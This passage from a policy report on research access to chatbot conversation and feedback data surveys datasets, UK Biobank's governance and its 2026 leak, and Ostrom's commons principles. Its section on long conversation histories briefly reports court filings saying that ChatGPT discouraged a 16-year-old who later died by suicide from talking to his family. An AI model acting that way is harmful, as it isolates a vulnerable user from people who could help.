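| ShareLM | Over 2.3 million conversations, mostly from other datasets | Existing datasets and a browser plugin | Inherits the biases of its sources | Yes |
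| Histories from 300 ChatGPT users | 138,000 conversations, December 2022 to January 2026 | Paid donation | Heavy users, mostly under 45 | No |
| Measure Protocol panel | Over 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 US users, July to October 2025 | Paid donation | People willing to share their chats for money | Not openly |

Every collection in the table depends on who is willing to take part. *Beyond Red Teaming*, from NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics, explains that researchers can't directly measure how unusual their donors are, so they can't fully correct for it with statistics. They can reduce the problem by making donation easier. The centre's researchers, who have collected social media data for over a decade, found that fewer people took part if they had to install a plugin or download their history than if they only had to give a Twitter username. Plugins also miss most phone use.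 A company could avoid both problems by adding a donation button to its own app.

Some researchers have one model play the user while another answers. This is cheap and puts nobody's privacy at risk. But as the Center for Humane Technology points out, checking whether the simulated users behave like real ones would require a large set of real conversations.

### Feedback collected for release

Researchers can publish feedback more easily than private chats if they tell participants beforehand that they will release it. In OpenAssistant, an open dataset, people wrote both sides of the conversations. This removes the risk of exposing someone's private use of a chatbot, but researchers can't use the dataset to study how people actually use one.

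PRISM, by contrast, had people talk to real models. The industry group MLCommons hosted the project, and its *Introducing PRISM* describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people in 38 countries had with 21 models. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to a survey of the person who gave it, so researchers can study whose preferences differ. Most of the conversations are about values or controversial issues, which makes PRISM a poor guide to everyday use. The University of Oxford researchers who led the project intended this focus, because people disagree much more about issues like abortion than about facts like the capital of France. Surprisingly, participants on average rated GPT-4 below Zephyr-7B, a much smaller model.

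Meta's Community Alignment is far larger, with 233,319 comparisons. Before collecting them, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). Participants' preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. The dataset's deliberately diverse answers make it good for studying disagreement, but its raters chose between answers that a normal product might never have shown them.

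OpenAI has also released the feedback collected for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its published rules, and the model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in areas such as politics, sexual content and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. The 80% agreement might therefore partly reflect what the model had learned from other people's feedback, rather than what the rules require.

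OpenAI changed some of its rules in response to participants' suggestions and set other suggestions aside. It also published the data, so outsiders can at least check how it interpreted the participants' views.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release from the same study, records the reasons behind people's preferences. It covers 986 prompts and contains about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, some written by participants and others supplied for them to rate. One prompt comes from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn him about the legal risks, but some also wanted it to object on moral grounds and others wanted a neutral tone. In a follow-up study, scores based on the criteria correctly predicted a participant's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's average ranking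 on about 75% of pairs. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

*CoVal* is probably the best public example of the written reasons that a useful archive would contain. But its prompts are synthetic, and OpenAI collected the answers for a study, so they may look quite different from the thumbs clicks, side-by-side choices and contractors' judgments that OpenAI gathers for its products. HH-RLHF is closer to real training data, because Anthropic used comparisons like those in it to train an early assistant. However, Anthropic published the dataset in 2022, before it released Claude.

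Public feedback data also covers some subjects much better than others. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia note that most existing datasets concentrate on general chat, because other subjects need expert raters, who are hard to recruit. A company that can afford those experts may hold feedback on medical or legal answers that no public project could match.

### Two proposals for wider access

When CDT published its paper in August 2024, Nicholas knew of no public case of an AI company sharing usage data with outside researchers. He proposed that companies make it easy for users to donate their chats, publish reports on how people use their products, and test ways of giving researchers direct access. He also said that social media platforms should identify AI-generated material in the data they give researchers. He asked lawmakers to protect people who collect donated chats and to encourage companies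 to report on high-risk uses.

He took seriously the companies' objections that chats contain secrets and that competitors can learn from them. Researchers at Berkeley, for example, trained a capable chatbot for about $300 using 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT. He thought companies could reasonably vet researchers and stop projects that threatened privacy, but shouldn't have the final say over what researchers publish. Neutral third parties could help approve projects. His model for a donation system was Twitter's former programme for academics, which also shows the weakness of voluntary access, since Twitter could end it at any time.

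Companies have done the most on usage reports, and the OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft studies all cover topics that Nicholas wanted covered. Donation has improved mainly through researchers' efforts. ChatGPT already let users download their chats in 2024, and the study of 300 users shows how much researchers can do with those files. Measure Protocol's members shared their Gemini histories in 2025, although a year earlier Nicholas had found no way to download them. But in August 2026 the Center for Humane Technology was still calling for a one-click way to donate chats. Direct access has progressed least, as the one-off partnerships show.

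CHT considers two larger solutions. In the first, AI companies would build a shared query system. A researcher would submit a question, and each company would run it on its own data and return only the results. The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System already works this way for drug safety, leaving health records with the hospitals and insurers that hold them. A shared system for AI data would let researchers study current models, compare companies and include users who would never volunteer.

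The second solution is donation on a much larger scale, with better privacy tools than WildChat has. CHT acknowledges that the donors would still be unrepresentative. It concludes that researchers should pursue both solutions, because the companies may never agree to the query system and donation doesn't require their help.

With a query system, as with partnerships, researchers would still have to trust that each company had included all the relevant data. Donated chats could provide a check. Researchers could ask a company to run a query on the accounts of a few hundred donors, then run the same query on the histories those donors had downloaded. If the results differed, somebody would need to explain why. This check is another reason to pursue both solutions, besides the risk that companies will refuse to cooperate.

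### What outsiders still lack

Recent conversations exist outside the companies, but mostly in private collections. The study of 300 users runs to January 2026 and the Measure Protocol panel to October 2025, and neither team has opened its data to others. Much of WildChat involves models that are now obsolete. A researcher can therefore study old behaviour with public data, or pay to collect a much smaller sample of new data.

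Long conversation histories are scarce for the same reason, though they can matter a great deal. The Center for Humane Technology describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT for months. According to court filings, he first asked for help with homework and later came to treat the chatbot as a confidant, and it discouraged him from talking to his family. The center advised the family's lawyers, so it isn't neutral about what caused his death. But the public knows how the conversations changed over time only because his family found them and sued, and a record of one session would not have shown that change.

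Donors can fill both gaps, given enough money and a safe place to keep the records, but they can't supply the instructions that companies give raters, which they have never seen. Public projects can publish their own instructions, as PRISM did with those asking people to talk about values, but these don't show what OpenAI or Google asks its contractors to reward.

Donors also cannot show which feedback a company used. Someone who downloads their ChatGPT history can include the answers they rated, and participants in the study of 300 users could earn $1 for doing so. The file shows what they clicked, but only OpenAI knows whether a click entered a training set, how much weight it carried, and which model it helped train. A trust that relied entirely on donations could therefore study how people use chatbots, but not how their feedback changes the chatbots.

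## What do biobanks show about running a shared research resource?

A trust that wanted to study how feedback changes models would need the companies' own records and would have to let many outsiders use them without losing control of them. Biobanks have long experience with this kind of sharing. They collect biological samples and health records and keep them for many studies, most of which nobody has thought of when the samples arrive.

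In *The Charitable Trust as a Model for Genomic Biobanks* (2003), David and Richard Winickoff proposed running biobanks as trusts. Donors would transfer their rights in their tissue to trustees, who would have to use the collection for the public's benefit. Donors would also have a say in how the research was governed. Trustees with a duty to the public and not only to the donors have a reason to give researchers access to the collection.

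UK Biobank, a charity that the Open Data Institute gives as an example of a data trust, comes close to this model. It has been very productive, but it has also had a serious failure. In April 2026, people offered its participants' data for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

### How UK Biobank works

Between 2006 and 2010, 500,000 people accepted an invitation to visit a UK Biobank assessment centre. They answered questions about their health and habits, gave samples, and let UK Biobank follow their health through medical records. They also gave broad consent, agreeing that researchers anywhere, in universities or companies, could use the data for health research in the public interest.

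The board includes representatives of the main funders: Wellcome, Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and two public bodies, the Medical Research Council and the National Institute for Health and Care Research. Participants have an advisory group, which comments on some applications.

In June, UK Biobank (2026) published a report by its Oversight Committee that sets out the access rules. An institution must show a record of genuine health research, and it can't be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. The institution describes its project, says which data it needs, and signs a standard three-year contract that forbids it to pass the data on. Researchers must publish their findings and return their results to UK Biobank for others to use. Staff later check that the papers match the approved project and that their authors are registered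 researchers.

Returning results to the shared resource would be just as useful for conversation data as it is for biobanks. If one team labelled thousands of chats for flattery, other teams could check those labels or build on them.

Researchers also pay for access. The Krantz Lab's *UK Biobank*, a guide for one group of users, lists the top tier, which includes whole genomes, at £9,000 for three years. It would take more than 2,200 of those fees to cover the £20 million that Wellcome provided for UK Biobank's cloud platform alone. An archive of conversations would probably need a large funder too.

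At first, researchers had to name a hypothesis and received only the data they needed to test it. In 2016–17 the charity's Access Committee began to accept exploratory projects with broader datasets. Safety researchers would want the same freedom. Movva and colleagues used a program to search for patterns that nobody had specified, which is how they found that Chatbot Arena voters voted against refusals.

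UK Biobank organises its controls around the Five Safes, a framework that developed from the work of Britain's Office for National Statistics.

| Principle | The question it raises | UK Biobank's original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Could the data identify someone? | Remove names, addresses, dates of birth and health service numbers, and withhold or blur other revealing details |
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use? | Approve only health research in the public interest |
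| Safe people | Who will use the data? | Vet institutions and researchers |
| Safe settings | Where will they use it? | Require each institution, by contract, to keep its copy secure |
| Safe outputs | Could the results expose anyone? | Review researchers' publications |

The last two answers relied heavily on researchers keeping their promises. Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers' data safe* describes stricter safeguards at another British health study, where researchers can use the data only in secure computing environments and their results pass through a checkpoint called an "airlock" before leaving. Both organisations followed the Five Safes, so the public can learn little from the label alone about how well an institution protects its data.

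The campaign group medConfidential had noticed the difference in March 2026, a month before the incident. It wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank seemed to have no output checks on its platform and that nobody independent had assessed whether the charity met the Five Safes.

### What open access produced

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, counts more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers based on UK Biobank data. That number doesn't measure how much patients have gained, but no single team could have studied so many questions. When UK Biobank closed its platform in April 2026, it had to notify 28,582 researchers.

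Sharing also attracted investment. Four companies joined Wellcome and UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, in paying to sequence the genomes of all 500,000 participants. In return, the companies could use the new platform from late 2020, less than a year before it opened to thousands of other approved researchers in September 2021.

### How the data got out

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. They downloaded de-identified data and analysed it on their own computers, which was normal at the time. Over the next 12 years, more than 4,000 projects received copies of the data.

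Genome data was too large to distribute as downloads, so in 2020 UK Biobank began developing a cloud platform where researchers could analyse it. They could still download almost everything else. Meanwhile, British policy was moving away from downloads. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *TRE Green Paper* argued for analysing data where it is held, though it accepted that existing research cohorts might continue as before. The UK government's *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) committed the National Health Service (NHS) to making secure environments the default. UK Biobank made its platform the default in mid-2024 and, with a few exceptions, stopped researchers from downloading participants' records.

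But the platform blocked downloads only of the files UK Biobank had supplied. Researchers could take out their own results, such as the summary statistics that journals publish, and nobody checked those results first. A researcher could therefore break the rules by copying participants' records into a new file and downloading it as though it contained results.

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace that Alibaba owns. UK Biobank was already paying a company to search the internet and the dark web for leaks, but none of its monitoring had found the listings. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

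One seller advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including their diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. Staff traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher said much the same about a temporary employee.

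The remaining listing included a screenshot of participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital contacted the seller and reviewed a dataset, but that dataset matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's codes ended up in the listing.

Staff could trace the leaks only because they could match the codes and records in a small sample to a particular project. A conversation archive could make leaks traceable in the same way by giving each project its own set of user codes. The codes would not prevent a leak, but researchers would know that staff could trace one to them.

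### What the investigators could not verify

The Oversight Committee established that the data was genuine, that staff could link it to approved projects, and that the platform had no output check. It also criticised the response. The full board heard about the incident a week after the first email. Participants heard later still, through emails sent between April 28 and May 1 and letters sent until May 7. Many therefore learned of it from the news, which angered them more than anything else about the timing or content of the response.

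Much of the rest comes from the hospitals, and UK Biobank could not independently confirm their accounts of the borrowed logins. The Committee didn't know what motivated the sellers or who stood to benefit. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data from the three listings but can't be certain. A contractor working for UK Biobank did obtain participants' records from one seller. Other people may have used the same gap without advertising what they took, because staff were still reviewing the platform's activity logs, which might be incomplete.

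The Committee was not fully independent either. UK Biobank's Q&A about the report lists the Committee's members as three UK Biobank trustees, two outside members of its Information Governance Committee and an independent security expert. The Committee's secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who was also one of the executives it interviewed. The findings are critical enough that the report doesn't look like a whitewash, but a new trust would do better to choose an outside investigator before anything goes wrong.

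UK Biobank and some researchers disagree about how much danger participants face. UK Biobank says it knows of no case in 14 years in which an outsider re-identified a participant without that person's cooperation. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute replies, in the Science Media Centre's collection, that the data has leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year. He adds that *The Guardian* showed that two facts about a participant can be enough to find their record. UK Biobank points out that the participant in that case had cooperated. But a relative or colleague might know the same two facts, and would have no reason to tell UK Biobank if they secretly used them to find the record.

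Many of those leaks were accidents. Researchers post their analysis code on public sites such as GitHub, as journals often require, and sometimes include participants' data. About 700 institutions have also failed to confirm that they deleted the data they had downloaded after their contracts ended. A better platform can't retrieve any of those copies, so a conversation archive should probably never allow downloads, even for its first and most trusted users.

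### The repairs and the long closure

The Committee made nine recommendations. Staff should report incidents to a new standing committee of the board within 24 hours, and UK Biobank should be able to contact every participant on the same day. UK Biobank should commission an outside review of its security, review its own access procedures, and set up a dedicated security team. It should get researchers to delete old downloads, with audits to check, and prevent any more participant data from leaving the platform. It should work with other research resources to commission studies of re-identification. The board should reconsider how much risk it is willing to accept.

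Most of these changes concern what happens after a researcher gets access. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue that oversight has to continue after the initial vetting, for as long as people use the data. If the hospitals' statements are true, the borrowed logins support this, because UK Biobank had vetted the owners of the accounts but other people were using them.

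The repairs have kept honest researchers out for months. At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform on April 23 and terminated analyses that were still running. It told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would be able to work on the platform but not take out any results. Later in the year, staff would begin checking results by hand, with limited capacity, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. The Committee's detailed timetable says that system will be completed between April and June 2027.

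UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for access. Outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, the public bodies that supply health records must approve, and each institution must have completed its training, reports and deletions. By mid-September, researchers were still asking when they could regain access. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins said on October 22 that an independent firm had confirmed the platform's security, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data.

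A University of Manchester notice for a December 16 event, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), refers to a "staged reopening". Access seems to be returning, though researchers still had none six months after the closure. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release in the first half of 2027.

Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that the closure had halted the work of PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. Other researchers, most of whom had done nothing wrong, warned UK Biobank about thesis deadlines and grant milestones.

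UK Biobank was already planning output checks before the incident, but adding them to such a large service was difficult. It estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 350 researchers. At that rate, an archive that started with 500 researchers would need only one or two staff, although text would probably take longer to check than tables. Starting with output checks and a small number of researchers is much easier than adding the checks after thousands of people depend on the service.

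### How far does the comparison with conversations go?

UK Biobank's participants joined to help research, and very few left after the incident. By May 22, UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals out of about 425,000 people it was contacting. An earlier news story about Chinese researchers' use of the data had led to 166 withdrawals. A conversation archive can't assume the same goodwill. People who asked a chatbot for help with a rash or a divorce didn't choose to contribute to research, and they might be far less forgiving if they learned from the news that strangers could read their chats.

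An archive also needs a way to reach people if something goes wrong. UK Biobank could write to its participants because it keeps their names and contact details, separately from the data it gives researchers. If nobody keeps a link between chats and accounts, as with the chats that Google and Anthropic have reviewed, nobody can warn the people in a leaked file or remove the chats of someone who wants to withdraw. The company, or a separate body that never sees the chats, could keep the link.

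The biggest difference between biobanks and collections of conversations is the kind of data they hold. UK Biobank mostly gives researchers structured data, such as a blood pressure reading or a diagnosis code, and it can make each field less revealing. For example, it gives locations only to the nearest square kilometre, or ten kilometres in thinly populated areas. It withholds unedited free text from medical records because a stray detail can identify someone. Conversations are almost all free text, so a trust that applied UK Biobank's rule to them would have almost nothing left to share.

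Technical protections for text may help, but "safe data" would still provide less of the protection, and the other four safes would have to provide more. Checking outputs would also be harder. UK Biobank tells researchers to round or suppress very small numbers, which is simple enough for a table. But a researcher who studies flattery may need to quote an example, and a rounding rule can't determine whether a quotation identifies someone.

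The comparison with biobanks works much better for paid raters' judgments, which can be stored as a record of the answer a rater chose, with a pseudonymous ID and some background on the rater. The prompts still need care, since some come from real users, but a trust could begin with prompts that raters or researchers wrote and with the companies' instructions to raters and AI judges. It could then learn to run a secure environment before taking in private chats.

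UK Biobank has only begun to address the privacy risk from trained models. The Committee warned that if researchers train a model on participants' data, someone might later prompt the model to reproduce that data. A reward model trained inside a conversation archive could reveal private information in the same way, so there is a privacy reason as well as a commercial one to keep such models inside. But then the archive has to provide enough computing power to train them. Thomas says that some imaging work takes months and isn't feasible on UK Biobank's platform, and UK Biobank allowed exceptions to its ban on downloads because imaging researchers objected. If safety researchers found an archive too slow or restrictive, they would probably press for exceptions as well.

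### Who controls the source?

UK Biobank collected its core data itself, but AI companies already hold their users' conversations and raters' judgments. A trust would have to get the data from them or get permission to use it where it is.

The medical records that UK Biobank receives from outside are a closer comparison. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reports that in February the government approved the use of coded records from family doctors, with NHS England legally responsible for them. UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had already agreed to keep those records off the platform until it had output checks. An outside supplier thus helped secure a safeguard that UK Biobank's other data lacked.

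AI companies could also insist on good security, but they could use the same power to delay research they disliked. A trust's agreement with them should therefore set the security conditions in advance and let someone else decide whether the trust has met them. UK Biobank's suppliers don't have the same conflict of interest. Its funders want researchers to use the data, and a study of heart disease is unlikely to embarrass them. AI companies that gave a trust data or money would be supporting research into their own products, so giving them board seats like those UK Biobank gives its funders would be risky.

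In the FDA's Sentinel System, which the Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to imitate, hospitals and insurers keep their records on their own computers. They convert the records to a common format so that each can run the same program. Someone who borrowed a researcher's login would have no central collection of records to steal. Rocher favours a similar approach for British health data and points to OpenSAFELY, a platform that sends researchers' code to the data.

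Queries work best when researchers know what they want to count, but they can mislead when someone needs to read the examples. Movva and colleagues, for instance, had to read individual cases to understand the Arena votes against refusals. AI companies would also have to agree on a common format for very different kinds of feedback.

Sentinel's partners also have less reason than an AI company to want a particular answer. An insurer has little to lose if a query shows that another company's drug causes heart attacks. An AI company would run queries about its own product, on records that only it could see. Sentinel's approach may therefore suit a question such as how often people ask chatbots about self-harm, where the company has less to hide and the chats are very private. It is less suited to finding out whether the company trained its model to flatter people. For that, the trust would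 need its own copy of the training feedback.

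## Do Ostrom's principles for commons fit conversation data?

A trust with its own copy of the companies' feedback would need rules for using it and people with the authority to change those rules. At UK Biobank, the board holds most of that authority, and participants only advise. Elinor Ostrom studied communities whose members had made the rules themselves, in some cases for centuries.

### An alternative to private ownership and state control

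In a 1968 essay, the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal gets all the profit from it but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin saw two ways to prevent this, private ownership and state control, and many policy writers insisted on one or the other.

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) turned the story into a game between two herders. If both limit their herds, each earns 10 units of profit. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Whatever one herder does, the other earns more by overgrazing, so both overgraze and earn nothing.

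A government can fix this by fining overgrazers 2 units, because overgrazing then earns 9 instead of 11. But officials make mistakes. If they fine overgrazers with probability y and careful herders with probability x, then against a careful neighbour restraint earns 10 − 2x on average and overgrazing earns 11 − 2y. Restraint earns more only if y is more than 0.5 higher than x. If officials fined 70% of overgrazers and 30% of careful herders, both herders would still earn more by overgrazing.

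Ostrom objected that Hardin's story treats herders as prisoners who can't change the rules of their own game, when real herders sometimes can. She didn't think that communities always do better than governments, and her book includes several communities that failed.

Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, signed articles in 1483 to regulate their shared summer pasture, forests and wasteland. They owned their fields and most of their meadows privately. A rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. An official fined villagers who broke the rule, and he kept half of each fine. Cheating was hard to hide, because each family's share of the cheese depended on a count of its cows as they went up the mountain. Cattle owners met every year, elected officials, and usually did maintenance work in proportion to the number of cows they sent.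 Outsiders who bought land in the village got no right to the pasture. The land has stayed productive for centuries.

### The eight principles

In a later chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalled spending weeks looking for specific rules that the lasting systems had in common, but she found none. Even neighbouring irrigation systems in Spain divided their water differently. The lasting systems did share more general features, which she called design principles.

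The table restates Ostrom's eight principles. "Harvesters" are people who take from the resource, such as herders or fishers. The last column comes from *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), which coded 77 cases from published research. A case supports a principle if a successful community followed it or a failed one didn't.

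| Principle | What it requires | Cases for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clearly defined boundaries | It is clear which people or households may harvest, and where the resource begins and ends | People: 53 to 10; resource: 29 to 13 |
| 2. Congruence between rules and local conditions | Limits on when, where, how and how much people harvest suit local conditions and match the labour, materials or money they must contribute | Suits conditions: 25 to 5; matches contributions: 20 to 2 |
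| 3. Collective-choice arrangements | Most people whom the everyday rules affect can take part in changing them | 36 to 13 |
| 4. Monitoring | Monitors actively check the resource and the harvesters, and are harvesters themselves or answer to them | Monitors exist: 50 to 13; they are accountable: 35 to 3 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Rule-breakers are likely to face penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, imposed by other harvesters, by officials who answer to them, or by both | 25 to 11 |
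| 6. Conflict-resolution mechanisms | Harvesters and officials can quickly take disputes to a cheap, local forum | 32 to 10 |
| 7. Minimal recognition of rights to organise | Outside government authorities don't challenge the harvesters' right to create their own institutions | 35 to 16 |
| 8. Nested enterprises (for resources within larger systems) | Harvesting, upkeep, monitoring, enforcement, dispute resolution and governance take place in several layers, with smaller organisations inside larger ones | 34 to 17 |

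Accountable monitoring is the principle that best separates success from failure. Accountable monitors were present in 27 of the 29 successful cases with relevant information and in only one of the nine failures. Other principles separate the two less well. For example, 13 of 20 failed communities had nested organisations. The principles are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a recipe. The coders also relied on what each study's author chose to mention, which may have made the pattern look clearer than it was.

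### If copying is free, what can run out?

Most of those cases involve forests, fisheries, pastures or irrigation water, all of which people can use up. Because using interaction data doesn't deplete it, an archive might not seem to need rules designed to prevent overuse.

Hess and Ostrom (2007) accept that sharing doesn't use up most knowledge, and add that useful knowledge does more good when more people share it. They still call it a commons because groups use and manage it together, and can mismanage it. Someone may fence it off, pollute it or fail to maintain it. They describe Ostrom's eight principles, which were drawn from small, homogeneous systems, as a possible starting point, and leave open whether they suit a large, complex knowledge commons.

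*The Knowledge Commons Framework* (Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison, 2017) defines a commons as a way of governing any kind of resource. Knowledge needs governing partly because people have to create it before they can share it, which takes scarce time and money. It also has no natural boundaries, so people have to set them. These are good reasons to govern knowledge as a commons, but they aren't much evidence that Ostrom's eight principles are the right ones to use. The framework offers a list of questions for studying each case instead of a new set of principles.

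Linåker and Runeson (2022), in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, applied Ostrom's principles to three projects. One shares road images and sensor data for self-driving cars, another alarm data from a research facility, and the third job adverts and CVs through the Swedish Public Employment Service. They found that such projects need to encourage people to use the data and contribute to it, whereas a pasture needs limits on use. The scarce resource was the effort of maintaining the data. They didn't compare projects that lasted with projects that failed, so their study shows how to reinterpret the principles but doesn't test whether following them helps.

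An archive of conversations would also need people to maintain it. But unlike most open data, it could lose some of its value through use.

Contributors' trust is the clearest example. A careless team has the same incentives as Hardin's herders, because it might get a paper out of a project that embarrasses users, while every other team shares the harm as people withdraw or become more guarded in what they type.

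Privacy can be used up too, even if every published result looks harmless. Suppose one team reports that 12 raters in a small country preferred answers critical of the government. Another team leaves out raters over 60 and reports 11. If only one rater was over 60, anyone who knows who that is can compare the two counts and learn their choice. The more results researchers publish, the more carefully the archive has to check the next one.

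Unseen test data also loses value with use. An archive could hold back some conversations for testing new models, but they would lose most of their value for this if a developer trained on them. Reporting scores also makes the test gradually less reliable, because developers can choose versions that scored well by chance. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a model on 100 hidden questions, and each version has a 70% chance of getting any question right. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 78% or 79% on average. If the developer launches that version, its reported score will overstate its accuracy by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the archive would still need to limit how often each company could run the test.

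Pollution is a further risk. Huang and Siddarth warn in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that AI-generated text may lower the quality of shared online resources, and that people may contribute less once a model can answer their questions. If raters asked a chatbot to write the reasons for their choices, researchers could mistake the chatbot's preferences for people's.

An archive therefore needs to limit what researchers publish and how often companies test, and to check where its records came from, but it does not need a quota on reading.

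### Who would belong, and who would decide?

Defining the data is the easy part of the first principle, because an agreement can list the products, dates and types of record it covers. Keeping outsiders away is harder. Ostrom's chapter for Ingram and Hong includes a suggestion that the principle should require members to be able to defend the resource, and a secure research environment makes that possible for an archive.

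Defining the members is harder. Everyone whose chats or judgments are in the archive has a good claim to belong, including people who have closed their accounts. Membership should go to people rather than accounts, because one person can open many accounts. Japanese villages dealt with a similar problem by giving rights in their shared forests and meadows to households rather than individuals, so that large families gained no advantage.

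Members also need to know that they are members. Many maps clearly show the boundaries of Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, but in one farming community in its buffer zone, almost 80% of the farmers surveyed knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries. Chatbot users would probably be no better informed about a data commons if it were described in a sentence in the terms of service.

An archive's rules affect users, raters, researchers and companies, so the third principle seems to require that they all vote, though they needn't all vote on everything. Ostrom and her colleague Edella Schlager divided property into five separate rights, which an archive could give to different people.

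| Right | In a shared forest | In a conversation archive | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter the forest | Analyse records in the secure environment | Approved researchers |
| Withdrawal | Take timber | Take out checked results | Approved researchers |
| Management | Regulate use and make improvements | Set the rules on research, privacy and upkeep | A council of users, raters and researchers |
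| Exclusion | Decide who may enter | Approve or refuse researchers | Independent trustees |
| Alienation | Sell or lease the other rights | Sell or license the data | Nobody |

Schlager found that fishers who held the first three rights could organise themselves, and that the right to exclude others helped them further. The right to sell mattered less than economists had assumed. A trust could therefore manage its copy of the data without the right to sell it, and that limit would also reassure users. The company would keep all its rights over the original.

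If everyone who elects the council had an equal vote, users would outvote everyone else, so each group should have its own seats. Companies should be able to raise objections about security and trade secrets, but their conflict of interest is a good reason to deny them a vote on which studies go ahead. Members could also leave everyday decisions to elected representatives, an option that the Mozilla Foundation's *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* describes.

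No group should have a general veto over research that uses the data. Hess and Ostrom describe the "tragedy of the anticommons", in which a resource goes underused because too many people hold rights over it. The legal scholar Michael Heller made this argument about biomedical patents. A single preference comparison can involve a user, a rater and a company, and if each could block any study, researchers might never get to use the data. Letting people withdraw their own records would protect them without stopping the study.

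An archive could meet only half of the second principle. It could easily match its rules to local conditions, with lighter controls on accepted code edits than on chats about health, but it would struggle to match benefits to contributions. A Törbel farmer with more cows did more work and got more cheese. A user who confides in a chatbot every night bears far more privacy risk than one who asks for recipes, but both benefit equally if research makes the chatbot safer. Researchers can at least give something back by paying fees and returning their results, as they do at UK Biobank.

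### Who would enforce the rules?

Monitoring often takes little effort in the commons that Ostrom studied. When irrigators take turns, the next farmer is usually at the canal and can see whether the previous one runs over time. Nobody is watching when a researcher works at a screen, so an archive would have to pay people to read activity logs and check outputs. Researchers could help by reviewing one another's projects, and they would have good reason to, because one team's leak could end everyone's access. At UK Biobank, a researcher reported the leak that paid monitoring had missed.

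The evidence for accountable monitors is strong, so the archive's monitors should answer to representatives of the users and raters. They would also have to check whether companies had deposited everything they promised, which is harder because it requires access to the companies' systems.

Graduated sanctions puzzled Ostrom at first, because she had learned from research on crime that punishments need to outweigh the gains. In many lasting commons, the first penalty was tiny. The offender learned from it that someone had noticed, and everyone else was reassured that the rules still applied. In some Japanese villages, patrols of "detectives" settled minor offences by demanding cash and sake, while the worst offenders risked banishment.

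One detective in the village of Hirano caught 30 people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official date. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. As punishment, they had to donate to the village school.

If a researcher tried to export a table with very small counts, an archive might block the file and explain why. After several attempts, it could suspend the project until the team had more training. Sharing a login could end the project, and deliberately copying conversations could lead to a permanent ban and legal action. If many careful researchers kept breaking the same rule, the archive should consider whether the rule was the problem, as it was in Hirano.

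Some first offences would be too harmful to treat gently, because nobody can take back a leaked conversation. Ostrom describes a comparable emergency in the village of Shiwa. During a severe drought, the temptation to break the dikes and steal water was so strong, even for the guards, that all the men patrolled together every night. The equivalent for an archive is to make records technically difficult to copy, so that the archive doesn't have to depend on punishment.

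Sanctions would work much less well against companies than against herders. Banishment is a serious threat to a herder who needs the pasture, but a company that never wanted to share its data might welcome being excluded.

Conflict resolution is probably the easiest principle to satisfy. A user might want a chat removed, a researcher might dispute a blocked result, or a company might complain that a quotation revealed a secret. A small panel could hear all of these cases, with no charge to users and a deadline of a few weeks.

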